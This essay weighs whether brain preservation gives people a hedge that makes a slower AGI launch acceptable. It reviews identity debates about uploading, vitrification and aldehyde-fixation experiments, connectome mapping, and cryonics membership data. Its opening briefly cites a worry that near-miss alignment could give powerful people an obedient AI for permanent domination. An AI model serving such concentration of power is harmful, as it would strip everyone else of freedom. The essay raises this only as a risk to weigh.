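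People who fear that preservation could trap them in a terrible future have even less reason to want a hurried launch of AGI. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that near-misses at alignment could typically lead to fates worse than death, for instance if powerful people got an AI that obeyed only them and used it to dominate everyone else forever. The living would face that danger too, so fearing it weakens the case for preservation but strengthens the case for caution. Frank_R ranked learning about AI safety above arranging to be preserved.

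### Would it be the same person?

Most doubts about whether the restored person would be the one who died concern emulation, because an emulation would run without the original brain. If doctors repaired that brain and restarted it, the result would look much like recovery from deep anaesthesia or severe cold.

On the psychological view of identity, a person could survive being uploaded. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, explains the reasoning before questioning it. On this view, a person is whoever has certain thoughts, memories and character traits, linked over time by a continuous flow of consciousness. If those mental states are patterns of information processing, they can move to another medium, as a sentence stays the same in ink, speech or Morse code. The thesis *From Carbon to Silicon* goes as far as advising a dying patient to choose an upload over a dangerous transplant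 of their own brain into a new body.

On the bodily view, uploading a person means that they die and someone similar is created. One version of this view is animalism, which holds that each of us is a living human organism. *Mental Transference (Mind up-loading)* (2021) argues that, for an animalist, uploading fails as a way to avoid death because it breaks the organism's continuity in space and time. The paper adds that defenders of uploading can't resolve the dispute by appealing to psychological continuity, since that assumes what they have to prove.

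The copy objection is that an emulation of a person's brain may be only a copy of that person. Suppose a technician scans a woman's brain and runs two emulations from the same file. Both remember her childhood and think they are her. They can't both be her, because they are two people who will soon have different memories, and neither is a better candidate than the other. But if neither is her while both are running, it seems odd that switching one off could make the other one her.

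In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a concrete one, like a printed copy of that novel. An abstract mind could have many instances, just as a novel can have many copies. The leading theories of personal identity treat the mind as concrete, so he concludes that they are incompatible with uploading.

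Two well-known philosophical views allow for copies. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that identity isn't what matters in survival. If what matters is that someone carries on a person's memories and character, two such people are no worse than one. On the closest-continuer view, a person survives as whoever continues them best, as long as nobody else does so equally well. A preserved woman would then survive if the operators ran one emulation of her but die if they ran two.

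AndyMcKenzie doesn't think the copy problem is a real concern. He points out that when brain activity stops and restarts, people don't usually say that someone was destroyed and replaced. This is a good argument that a gap in activity needn't end a person, but it supports repair more than emulation, because in all the familiar cases the same brain starts up again.

Intuitions about whether a person would survive uploading don't settle much. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* traces one worry about such intuitions to cases that Bernard Williams published in 1970. People tend to think that they go where their minds go when a later person is described as having someone's psychology but not their body, but that they stay with their bodies when the later person has the body but not the psychology. If the way a story is told can push the same reader in opposite directions,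 a strong feeling about uploading may be very weak evidence.

Philosophers are divided too, though more of them are pessimistic. In 2020, about 1,000 of them answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, and 54% called it death while 27.5% called it survival. They may object more to the computer than to the copying. Carroll (2009), in *Who Are You?*, reported an earlier poll of 931 philosophers about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. There 36% chose survival and 31% chose death. (The two polls had different respondents, so the comparison is only rough.)

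An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects c. It assumes that preservation has a 50% chance of leading to a working person with the right memories, and that four in five of those restorations would be emulations and the rest repairs. The delays below come from the timing model's 20% case.

| View of survival | c | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity is enough | 50% | 7.4 years |
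| Undecided, giving emulation a 27.5% chance of being survival | 21% | 2.7 years |
| The body or brain must continue | 10% | 1.6 years |

Someone who holds the closest-continuer view could fall anywhere from the top row to the bottom row, depending on how often they expect operators to run several copies. Someone who thinks an organism is gone for good once its life processes stop might set c to zero, even for repair.

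The bottom row also matters when choosing which procedure to buy. Aldehydes end the brain's biological function, so a person who cares about keeping the same living brain has some reason to prefer cryonics without aldehydes, even if aldehydes preserve fine detail better. Erler's call for separate research into biological survival bears on this choice.

Gäb cares about what he calls the minimal self, the quality that makes an experience his. If a cable made one person's brain mirror another's, both would see the same flower and feel the same way about it, but each would still have their own experience. No theory explains what makes an experience belong to one person and not another, so Gäb can't say whether his own experiences would continue after an upload. He still thinks a dying person should probably accept an upload, because they have nothing to lose.

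Preservation makes sense for someone who is already dying. But the hedge argument is that people should accept a later AGI partly because they could be preserved. Someone who would have lived to see an earlier launch has something to lose by waiting, so even a small chance that the upload is someone else is a real risk for them.

People who hold a person-affecting view most need the hedge, but they also have the most reason to worry about whether an emulation would be the person who died. If it is a new person, running it gives nothing to the one who died, however happy the emulation is. A view that adds up happiness regardless of who has it would still count the emulation's life in full.

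### A gap in the middle of a life

Bostrom's worry about dropping out of society fits the good future he describes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where people live on "together with friends and family". Someone who wakes alone after a century might have a long life without much of what made them want one.

This loss grows with the length of the gap. At the 2.5% yearly death rate in the timing model, about 78% of the people alive when someone enters storage would still be alive ten years later, but only 29% after 50 years. Families could also enter storage one by one and wake together. The hedge argument mostly concerns delays of years or decades, so it avoids the worst of this loss unless revival comes much later than AGI.

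An interruption can make a restored life less valuable without making it worthless. If someone values a restored life at 80% of an uninterrupted one, a c of 25% has the same effect as a c of 20%. In the model with a 20% starting risk, this shortens the best delay from 3.2 years to 2.6. This adjustment covers only the preserved person's loss, and leaves out the loss to the living, who go without them in the meantime. Story also mentions evidence that cryopreservation can disrupt mourning, and notes that some people choose to die early, giving up part of their remaining life, to spare their brains further damage from disease.

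Story has a deeper objection to assuming that revival would be good at all. Living in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that changes people's goals and preferences and teaches them things they couldn't have known beforehand. People today can't confidently judge a life after revival, just as somebody in 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the modern United States would suit them.

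This is a fair point against simple arguments for cryonics, but it does little to favour haste. People who lived through a successful launch and then for another 1,400 years would change enormously too. They would have the advantage of changing gradually and in company. Even so, anyone who thinks the far future is too strange to value has less reason to gamble on reaching it early. (In the 2020 poll of philosophers, 45% would choose immortality and 41% would not.)

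### For those who already count future generations

As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes, Bostrom showed in 2003 that if delaying technology makes extinction less likely, even a very long delay can be best for someone who gives full weight to future generations.

Such a person already has a reason to wait, and may also see less value in preservation itself. By the time anyone can revive the dead, society will probably be able to create new people at will. On a strict total view, which counts wellbeing no matter whose it is, there is little reason to prefer a revived person to an equally happy new one. AndyMcKenzie rejects the idea that people are replaceable. He argues that one life of 100 years is better than two of 50 in equal health, because involuntary death greatly distresses the living. But even a reader who accepts this argument could be thinking of much larger stakes.

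In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several critics said that an analysis of existing people's interests should include their wishes for their children to thrive and humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but pointed out that concern for parents favours an earlier one. Preservation eases that conflict. A woman who wants a safe world for her daughter and more time for her father can support a delay without giving up on his survival, at least to the extent that she trusts the procedure and he is willing to use it.

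Sick and dying people may not want to put their families in severe danger for a chance at a cure. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked these patients whether they would.

A donor concerned mainly with future generations also has to weigh preservation against direct work on safety. AndyMcKenzie more or less agrees that if someone could cut extinction risk by 0.01% for between $100 million and $1 billion, that would be a better use of extra money than funding brain preservation for its direct effects. To justify funding preservation, such a donor would therefore need to believe that it makes other people more patient about AGI.

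## Laboratory experiments on what preserved brains retain

Nobody has revived a mammal after preserving its whole brain, so no experiment measures c directly. Researchers can instead test whether a procedure preserves the structures that memories probably depend on, and whether small pieces of tissue work again after rewarming. Both kinds of result are relevant to c, though even clear images of preserved synapses don't show that a person could be restored.

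### What would have to survive

Long-term memory is usually thought to depend on both the pattern and the strength of the synapses that connect neurons. A synapse's strength depends partly on its size, which an electron microscope can show, and partly on its receptors and other proteins, which are harder to see. A preserved brain would have to keep enough of both for someone to work out how signals used to flow through it.

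Nectome's *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough* supports this view mainly with cases of people whose brains shut down and restarted. Surgeons performing some heart and brain operations cool the patient to between 14 and 20 °C and stop the circulation, and the patient's brain waves go flat. In one study of 109 such patients, 75% were alert, oriented and neurologically normal soon after surgery. In 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish radiologist, fell through ice into freezing water. Her body cooled to 13.7 °C, and she had no heartbeat for two and a half hours, but she lost only some very recent memories. That loss makes sense if new memories take time to alter the synapses, and it suggests that even an excellent preservation might lose memories from shortly before death.

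These recoveries can't show which parts of the structure matter, because a chilled brain keeps all of its parts. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies *C. elegans*, used this point to argue against cryonics in MIT Technology Review in 2015. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, but they can't work out from it how each synapse behaves, because that depends on molecules the diagram doesn't show.

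Nectome argues that fixation preserves the brain's molecules as well. Glutaraldehyde, its preferred fixative, crosses cell membranes in seconds and turns the inside of a cell into a gel in under two minutes. A single synapse holds roughly a million protein molecules of one to two thousand kinds, and biologists have used antibodies to locate 62 of these kinds inside fixed synapses. Another team compared frozen rat brain with tissue that had been fixed, dried and embedded in wax, and found no measurable difference in protein content. Because the team measured proteins in bulk, the result is good evidence that proteins stay in the tissue, but weaker evidence that each one stays in place.

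The usual test is less ambitious. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, who started the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010, asks whether someone looking at three-dimensional electron microscope images can follow each synapse back to the neurons it belongs to. If so, the brain is *traceable*. This is good evidence that the wiring has survived, but a failed test is harder to interpret because a better instrument might recover a path that today's microscopes can't follow.

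Biologists who hope to revive the original tissue would rather test whether it still works. In the 1980s, the cryonics researchers Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf washed the blood out of dogs, cooled them to just above freezing and revived them. The dogs later ran around the laboratory, but they had received no antifreeze and had never been cooled below freezing. Aurelia Song, a co-founder of Nectome and the researcher behind the Asterisk essay, argues that reversing a mild version of a procedure proves little if the full version destroys the synapses.

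### Why minutes matter

To preserve a whole brain quickly, technicians have to deliver the chemicals by *perfusion*, which means pumping fluid through the blood vessels. In a living animal, the vessels are open and the fluid reaches the whole brain, but the vessels begin to close once the heart stops.

*Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain*, by McKenzie, de Wolf and colleagues, describes how this happens. Clots and other debris block some vessels. Cells around the capillaries swell and squeeze them, while cells in the vessel walls contract and narrow them further. Eventually the walls break down. Restarting the pump then doesn't restore flow everywhere, a problem doctors call *no-reflow*. Any region the fluid doesn't reach gets neither fixative nor antifreeze. Blood thinners, clot-dissolving drugs, cooling and higher pressure may all help, but each can also damage the tissue.

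After the heart stops, the cells' own enzymes start to digest them. Darwin and Leaf measured the effect of delay in cats by varying the time between the last heartbeat and the start of perfusion. The brains often looked well preserved under a light microscope, but an electron microscope showed that a 30-minute delay had extensively damaged the synapses. Light microscopy alone therefore doesn't prove that a brain is well preserved.

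Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers used a perfusion system called BrainEx to restore some cellular function in pigs' brains hours after death. They got fluid moving through the small vessels again up to four hours after death, at body temperature. Some synapses became active, though the brain as a whole showed no organised electrical activity. So vessels that have closed don't necessarily stay closed, and the time limit depends partly on the fluid being pumped. The researchers were not trying to find out whether every connection remained traceable, and the results in cats give reason to doubt that it did.

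### Vitrification without fixative

In conventional cryonics, technicians cool the body, replace the blood with a clear solution and then raise the concentration of antifreeze chemicals, or *cryoprotectants*, in stages until it is high enough for the tissue to vitrify at around −120 °C. Because the proteins haven't been chemically bonded together, the tissue could in principle work again if someone could warm it evenly and wash the chemicals out.

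The blood-brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's vessels, makes preservation difficult because it keeps most substances out. M22, the solution that the cryonics organisation Alcor uses, pulls on water about 100 times as strongly as blood plasma does, so water leaves the brain faster than M22 can enter. The brain can lose half its weight and shrink visibly away from the skull, which practitioners take as a sign that the perfusion went well.

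Microscope images of some preserved brains show synapses, but the fibres between them are squashed together and nobody can trace them, which makes the wiring hard to check.

Greg Fahy, who pioneered vitrification, and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine tackled this problem in a 2026 preprint, *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. They perfused rabbit brains with M22 for an hour, vitrified them, rewarmed them and only then fixed them for microscopy. They saw no ice damage, but the tissue was as compressed as in earlier experiments. In other rabbits, they washed out part of the M22 before fixing the brain, to see whether it would swell back to normal. At an intermediate concentration it partly did, and neurons and synapses became recognisable again. When they diluted the M22 further, some neurons burst. Fahy's team attributes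 this to removing the chemicals too fast and says it has since solved the problem in unpublished work.

The preprint also includes human tissue. A 73-year-old man dying of cancer donated samples of his brain. The brain had been low on oxygen for two days before he died, and was kept cold without circulation for three hours afterwards. After perfusing the brain with M22, the researchers kept small pieces of its cortex in liquid nitrogen for four years. They found no ice and mostly intact cells. When they diluted the M22 in some pieces, the cells regained their normal shapes.

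From this, Fahy and colleagues conclude that both animal and human brains can keep most of their fine structure without aldehydes. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a review on LessWrong, is more cautious. It notes that the team examined the shrunken human tissue with an electron microscope but the rehydrated tissue only with a light microscope. Shrinkage can hide broken membranes and washed-out patches, which electron microscope images of the rehydrated tissue might have revealed. The reviewer has argued for aldehyde fixation, a rival method, but praises the preprint warmly and calls the unpublished washout technique "fantastic news".

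Fahy's team declares no competing interest, but Song describes 21st Century Medicine as effectively Alcor's research arm. Song also has a competing interest, as a co-founder of a rival. Researchers could resolve the dispute by fully rehydrating vitrified brains and tracing connections in randomly chosen places. No one had yet done this in animals when *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked people in the field to predict when someone would.

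### Mouse tissue that worked again

The best evidence that brain tissue can function after vitrification comes from *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, *PNAS*, March 2026). The team, based in Erlangen, Germany, first reported results in early 2025. They studied the hippocampus, a region that mammals need to form new memories.

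The researchers cut mouse brains into slices about a third of a millimetre thick and soaked them in rising concentrations of cryoprotectant. They cooled the slices on a copper block at about 130 °C per second, kept them vitrified (in a glassy state without ice) for up to a week, rewarmed them at about 80 °C per second and washed out the cryoprotectant in stages. Vitrified slices stayed glossy and transparent, while those with ice turned dull, so the team could see failures as they happened.

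They also vitrified whole brains inside the skull. Their first attempts, which raised the concentration of cryoprotectant gradually through the blood vessels, dried the brain to about 45% of its normal weight, and it never responded to stimulation again. Alternating between cryoprotectant and a watery solution kept the weight near 70%. They stored these brains at −140 °C for one to eight days, then rewarmed them and cut slices to test.

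One test was for *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in a synapse's response after a rapid burst of stimulation. Neuroscientists widely regard it as a basis of learning.

| Measurement | Untreated slices | Vitrified slices | Slices from vitrified whole brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen use at rest (pmol per minute) | 173 | 131 | 138 |
| Response an hour after stimulation, CA1 region (% of baseline) | 158 | 138 | – |
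| Response an hour after stimulation, dentate gyrus (% of baseline) | 125 | 148 | 125 |

Oxygen use fell by about a quarter in the vitrified slices, but it fell almost as much in slices that got the chemicals without the deep cooling, so the cryoprotectant caused most of the drop and vitrification added very little. Synapses in the CA1 region strengthened by about a third less than normal, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, that difference could equally be chance or real damage.

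The results strengthen the case that function depends on structure, because the tissue started working again after being vitrified (glass-like) at temperatures where its molecules were effectively still. In a chilled patient, the molecules keep moving.

Potentiation shows that a slice can still change in the way learning requires, but not that it retains old memories. An old memory is a particular set of synaptic strengths that existed before the mouse died, and the team did not check whether any such set survived. They did find a normal balance between excitation and inhibition, which they take as a sign that vitrification hadn't badly distorted those strengths.

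The whole-brain results are also a best case. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and German and colleagues acknowledge leaving the failures out of their measurements. The successful attempts yielded working slices, not whole working brains, and the slices would have deteriorated within 10 to 15 hours whether vitrified or not. The mice were healthy, and the team preserved their brains without delay after death. A human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, and the team says its cooling and warming method is already near its size limit. German told BBC Science Focus, in *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, that the work was a proof of principle, "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis".

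German and colleagues caution against maximising brain shrinkage. If a mouse brain dried to 45% of its weight can't recover, practitioners of conventional cryonics should be wary of treating extreme shrinkage as a success. A brain that has lost its function might still retain its wiring, but avoiding aldehydes would then no longer have its main advantage.

The German Society of Cryobanks helped fund the study, according to SciTechDaily. German also co-wrote the review of failed perfusion with Emil Kendziorra, who founded the cryonics company Tomorrow Biostasis. Two other papers make the slice results more credible. Years earlier, *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* reported that rewarmed rat slices had a potassium-to-sodium ratio 91 to 108% of normal, a basic sign of living cells. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reported that small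 clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells had similar electrical activity after vitrification to clumps that had never been cryopreserved.

### Fixing the brain first

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation is not intended to let the tissue be restarted. Song devised it in 2015 while working under Fahy at 21st Century Medicine. It combines chemical fixation, which neuroscientists could do almost instantly but which gave them no good way to keep a brain for a century, with the cryonicists' method, which could keep a brain indefinitely but damaged it while the antifreeze was going in.

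Once fixed, the brain stops decaying and can withstand a long perfusion, so the technician can add cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid crushing the cells. Getting the cryoprotectant past the blood-brain barrier was the hardest step in nine months of work on rabbits, while adapting the method to pigs took a day.

Hayworth's foundation had offered $100,000 to anyone who could preserve a mammal's brain in a traceable state likely to last at least 100 years. Hayworth spent three days watching Song preserve the brains of a rabbit and a pig. According to the foundation's record of the rabbit test, *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, Song perfused the living animal through the arteries of its neck, and Hayworth saw the brain go into storage at −135 °C and come out solid the next day. He put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them, and did the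 final cutting and imaging himself.

No one can image an entire mammal brain at that resolution, so he examined randomly chosen samples from many regions, at 8 and 16 nanometres. A synapse is about 100 nanometres wide. He and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who specialises in mapping the brain's wiring, traced neurons through the images and agreed that both brains passed. The foundation awarded the small-mammal prize in 2016 and the large-mammal prize in 2018, and published all the images.

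Song had once volunteered for the foundation, running its website and raising money, so the judges knew the person they were assessing. But the sampling was random and the data are public, so favouritism is a poor explanation for the result. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review from within the field, still listed this technique as the only one shown to preserve a mammal's connectome.

The prize results have two limits that matter for c. First, the test lasted only a day, so the claim that a brain could be stored for a century rests on an argument that very little can change in vitrified tissue. Second, the animals were alive when the fixative reached them. The foundation said in its announcement of the second prize, *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, that the way was now clear to develop a "last resort" medical option, but doctors can't legally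 start embalming a living patient.

### Starting after the heart has stopped

Song spent the next nine years on that problem. At first she hoped that preservation could begin up to two hours after a person's death, which would have let Nectome work with ordinary hospices. Experiments on rats suggested a limit of about 12 minutes. That was too short for natural deaths, which happen at unpredictable times, so the company designed its procedure around assisted dying, where a terminally ill person takes prescribed medication at a planned hour while a team waits in the building.

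*Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, a 2026 preprint from Nectome, reports the main test of the new procedure. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (New Scientist, 2026) describes the steps. About ten minutes after a pig's heart stopped, the team inserted a tube into the heart, flushed out the blood and pumped in aldehydes, followed by cryoprotectants. They then cooled the brain to about −32 °C and examined samples from its outer layer.

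When perfusion began about 18 minutes after death, the samples showed clear cell damage. When it began just under 14 minutes after death, they showed intact neurons and synapses, and the team could trace connections through three-dimensional images. The preprint therefore gives about 14 minutes after death as the limit for starting to wash out the blood.

People often treat that limit as more precise than it is. It comes from comparing two delays in pigs, and the real limit could lie anywhere between them or vary from animal to animal. It would be shorter in people who already have clots in their vessels, as those who die after a long illness may, and better blood thinners or a better washout fluid might lengthen it. The experiment does show that fixation can work after the heart has stopped, which nobody had demonstrated in a large mammal before.

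The storage temperature, −32 °C, is also new. The brain isn't a glass at that temperature, so chemical reactions continue slowly. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the team's estimate that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1% in 6,000 years at about −35 °C. This is a projection from chemistry, and no long-term storage test supports it.

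A demonstration on a rat provides a rough check of preservation quality. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched it while deciding whether to recommend funding for Nectome. Song recounts in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that she gave the rat a blood thinner and a lethal drug, waited five minutes after its heart stopped, and perfused it for nine hours. She cut the brain in half, put one half in a freezer at −32 °C, and left the other in an oven at 60 °C for 12 hours. Critch used a random number generator to choose four slices from each half and took them to a microscopy laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and nearly identical in quality.

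Song equates the night in the oven to at least a week at room temperature. That fits a rule of thumb from her Asterisk essay, that reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling. By the same rule, the night in the oven is equivalent to only about ten months at −32 °C, though the rule is crude and many reactions slow down far more in the cold. The oven test is reassuring about a power cut, but the claim that a brain would keep for millennia still rests on theory. As a hedge, preservation has to last only years or decades, and storing the brain in a glassy state at a lower temperature would be a more cautious way to do that.

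The outside checks on Nectome's results so far come from people with some connection to the company. Nectome received a $550,000 investment that Critch recommended. Hayworth, who imaged the pig tissue, has known Song since her volunteering days, but he has also given Nectome an unfavorable assessment of a human brain she preserved. Song perfused that brain, from a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease, about 90 minutes after his assisted death, and she calls it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. Some regions received no fluid. Hayworth looked at images from a region that did and judged that nobody could trace the connections even there. Song agreed and published the images, saying that the damage "scares me".

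Some structure lasts much longer than 14 minutes. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a 2026 case report, describes a woman whose brain was placed in fixative only after an autopsy 20 hours after her death. Pathologists soaked it for two weeks and took a tiny sample from the back. They could still make out synapses, but holes had opened throughout the surrounding tissue. It is unknown whether anyone could someday reconstruct the wiring from a brain like hers, which matters because most people can't schedule their deaths.

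Soaking avoids the problem of blocked vessels, but it is slow. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* used CT scans to track cryoprotectant as it entered fixed human brains, and it took about ten months to spread evenly. Brains put in the freezer too early had what looked like ice damage.

Cryobiologists have had mixed reactions to the pig result. Brian Wowk of 21st Century Medicine told New Scientist that it showed that the line between life and death is more complicated than the loss of vital functions. João Pedro de Magalhães, who studies ageing at the University of Birmingham, stressed that the method fixes the brain with toxic chemicals, with no expectation that the brain could live again. He also rejects the idea that a reconstruction from his connectome would be him.

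### Reading the wiring

Even a perfectly preserved brain can't be emulated until someone can read its structure. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Mammalian brains are much harder to map. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, which took seven years according to New Scientist.

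Another team published images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample.

A complete mouse brain is roughly 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample. One obstacle was staining, because the heavy metal that makes membranes visible under an electron microscope tends to soak in unevenly and can crack the tissue. *Whole brain staining*, from Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard, describes a 12-step method that carries the metal through an entire mouse brain without cracks. The laboratory calls this a necessary step towards the first mouse connectome.

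This slow progress is a weaker objection to the hedge argument than it looks. The restoration probability is conditional on AGI having gone well, and for a civilisation with friendly superintelligence, scanning a million cubic millimetres would presumably be an engineering job that it could take its time over. Even a superintelligence couldn't recover a destroyed trace, so evidence about the tissue should count for much more in estimating c than evidence about the speed of today's microscopes.

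Building a working model from a wiring diagram is a better test of whether the diagram contains what matters. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's diagram into a simulation. They gave every neuron the same rule, to add up its inputs and fire when the total passed a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used each neuron's predicted chemical messenger to decide whether it excited or inhibited its targets. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed also became active. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the simulation's other predictions.

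A map made from dead, fixed tissue can predict some behaviour without any recording from the living animal, which is encouraging for preservation. But feeding is a reflex that every fly shares, so the simulation didn't test whether the map held anything that one particular fly had learned.

Building the same kind of model for a mouse would require a complete diagram of the mouse's brain. Many recent "digital brains" are instead neural networks trained on recordings from living animals or people. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), for example, scans volunteers while they watch scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they saw. Neuroscientists may learn a lot from such models about how brains work in general, which would help anyone trying to interpret a preserved one. But such models can't be made directly from a preserved person, who has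 no brain activity to record. Someone who expects to be emulated might therefore have some reason to collect recordings of their brain activity while alive.

### Has a memory ever survived?

Memory has survived vitrification and revival in one species, the worm *C. elegans*. In 2015, Natasha Vita-More, a longtime advocate of cryonics, and Daniel Barranco trained young worms by exposing them to a smell, then vitrified and revived them. When tested as adults, the worms still responded to the smell as trained animals do. Fight Aging!, in *21st Century Medicine Wins the Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize* (2016), cited this result together with the preserved rabbit brain as "good, unequivocal evidence" that preserving a brain preserves the mind.

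The experiment is good evidence about worms but weaker evidence about larger brains. *C. elegans* is only a millimetre long, and laboratories routinely freeze and thaw it. The cryoprotectant soaks in through its body, so it doesn't have to cross a blood-brain barrier or pass through blood vessels that may close. An early exposure to a smell is also a very simple memory. The experiment does disprove the claim that vitrification must erase memory in every nervous system, and it remains one of the few preservation studies to test memory itself.

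An animal whose brain has been fixed can't be woken, so researchers would have to test for a memory by reading it from the tissue. Marco Uytiepo and colleagues at Scripps Research made partial progress towards this in 2025. They trained mice to fear a place, used a genetic label to mark the neurons active during the training, and about a week later fixed the brains and examined those neurons under an electron microscope. The marked cells had more of the connection points that link a single fibre to several partners at once. Learning had left a visible change in structure that survived fixation. But the researchers knew in advance what the mice had learned and which cells to look at, and they couldn't have worked out the memory from the images alone.

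Songbirds may offer an easier route. A male zebra finch learns one song and repeats it for life, and as he sings, neurons in one small brain region fire in a fixed order. Seung proposed in 2009 that if those neurons are wired in a chain, a map of their connections should reveal the order. A researcher could then predict the timing of that activity from the dead bird's brain and check the prediction against recordings made while the bird was alive.

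A success of this sort in an aldehyde-fixed brain would be the most important evidence yet for a high c, because it would connect the clean images to something an individual had learned. A failure would be less decisive, because the memory might be gone or might be stored in a code that nobody yet knows how to read. The researchers in Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay who expected to decode a memory within five years had not done so when he wrote in August 2026.

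## Records of preservation organisations: sign-ups, delays and losses

Few people undergo preservation, so the laboratory results matter to few people. Robert Ettinger, the Michigan physics teacher whose 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched cryonics, thought that freezing might become standard care for the dying within five years. The Cryonics Society of California preserved the first person, the psychology professor James Bedford, in 1967, as Song recounts in Asterisk. Organisations around the world have now preserved roughly 700 people, about as many as die every six minutes.

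### Who has signed up

Cryonics organisations call the people in storage *patients* and those who have arranged to be preserved *members*. Alcor, in Arizona, had 1,500 living members and more than 250 patients in November 2025, according to Sharyl Attkisson's *Frozen* (2025).

The Cryonics Institute (2024), in Michigan, reported 2,255 members, 264 human patients and 269 pets as of 1 December 2024. By 2026, Wikipedia's article *Cryonics Institute* listed 2,322 members and 278 human patients. These membership totals seem to include the human patients, because the comparison site CryoComparisons lists 1,995 members and 268 patients for March 2025, which add up to the 2,263 it gives for the institute's whole community. Subtracting the patients from the 2026 total leaves about 2,040 living members.

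Tomorrow Bio, founded in Berlin in 2020, stores its patients in Switzerland. It had about 700 paying members in November 2024 and had preserved four people by the end of 2023, according to Fortune (2024). CryoComparisons lists more than 750 members and 20 patients for the company, but the date it gives is probably a year too early. *Over 30 people paid 200 thousand euros each to be hibernated* (Williams, 2026) gives the latest count, over 30 patients, though its description of dead people as "hibernated" is a reason for some caution about the source.

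The news site RuNews24's *109 россиян заморозили для будущего воскрешения* (2026) puts the Russian total at 109 cryopreserved people, second only to the United States. KrioRus is the main organisation in Russia. Yinfeng in China preserved its first patient in 2017, and Southern Cryonics in Australia did so in 2024. Both have probably preserved too few people to change the world total much.

| Organisation | People preserved | Living members | Date of patient count |
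|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics Institute | 278 | about 2,040 | 2026 |
| Alcor | more than 250 | 1,500 | November 2025 |
| Russian organisations | 109 | – | October 2026 |
| Tomorrow Bio | over 30 | over 750 | October 2026 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | 21 | – | spring 2026 |
| Nectome | none | – | spring 2026 |

The figures for Sparks, a non-profit in Salem, Oregon, and for Nectome come from Harms. The three organisations with membership figures together have about 4,300 living members, or roughly one in every two million people worldwide.

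Harms thinks fewer than 50 people a year undergo cryopreservation worldwide, and the organisations' totals fit that estimate. Alcor added about 19 patients a year between the end of 2021 and early 2025. The Cryonics Institute adds perhaps ten a year, and Tomorrow Bio has averaged about nine since the end of 2023.

About 62 million people die each year. Fifty preservations a year would be one in every 1.2 million deaths, an uptake of 0.00008%. If preservation worked half the time, c for the whole population would be 0.00004%. In the timing model's 20% case, a c that low would justify delaying AGI by less than two extra minutes. If preservation always worked, that extra delay would only double. Low uptake alone therefore makes the hedge almost worthless to humanity as a whole at present.

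### Has AI brought people in?

If people were turning to preservation because they expected AI to revive them, membership should have risen faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Alcor's record is the easiest to check, because it counts people as members only once they have completed all the legal and financial arrangements. The two earliest rows below come from archived Alcor pages.

| Date | Alcor members | Alcor patients |
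|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 1,287 | 175 |
| End of 2021 | 1,397 | 189 |
| February 2025 | 1,442 | 248 |
| November 2025 | 1,500 | more than 250 |

Membership grew by 55 a year up to the end of 2021 and by only about 14 a year over the next three years. Deaths explain part of the slowdown, since members who die are counted as patients instead. The later jump of nearly 60 in nine months may be a real change or come from rounding. Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* describes Alcor's recent modernisation as the beginnings of a commercial industry, which would be a more ordinary explanation for the jump than AI.

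On an archived page, the Cryonics Institute lists seven new members in 1990 and 41 in 1999, and attributes the jump in the late 1990s to its first website. It gained 111 members in 2016.

Tomorrow Bio grew quickly during the AI boom, from nothing to more than 700 members in about four years. Its co-founder Emil Kendziorra told Fortune that the typical customer is a healthy person aged 30 to 40 who works in technology, a group likely to have strong views about AI. But the company also offered Europeans a local service with an ambulance and a medical team, so it is unclear whether AI drove its growth.

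Most members this young will not die for decades, so if AGI comes soon, today's sign-ups will add little to the yearly number of cases before then. Some will also drop out. The Cryonics Institute says at least a fifth of members who pay yearly let their membership lapse.

### How long people wait

After a person's heart stops, a cryonics team can do little to cool or perfuse the body until someone with legal authority declares death. According to Wikipedia, the Cryonics Institute's ideal is to begin within two minutes and no later than 15.

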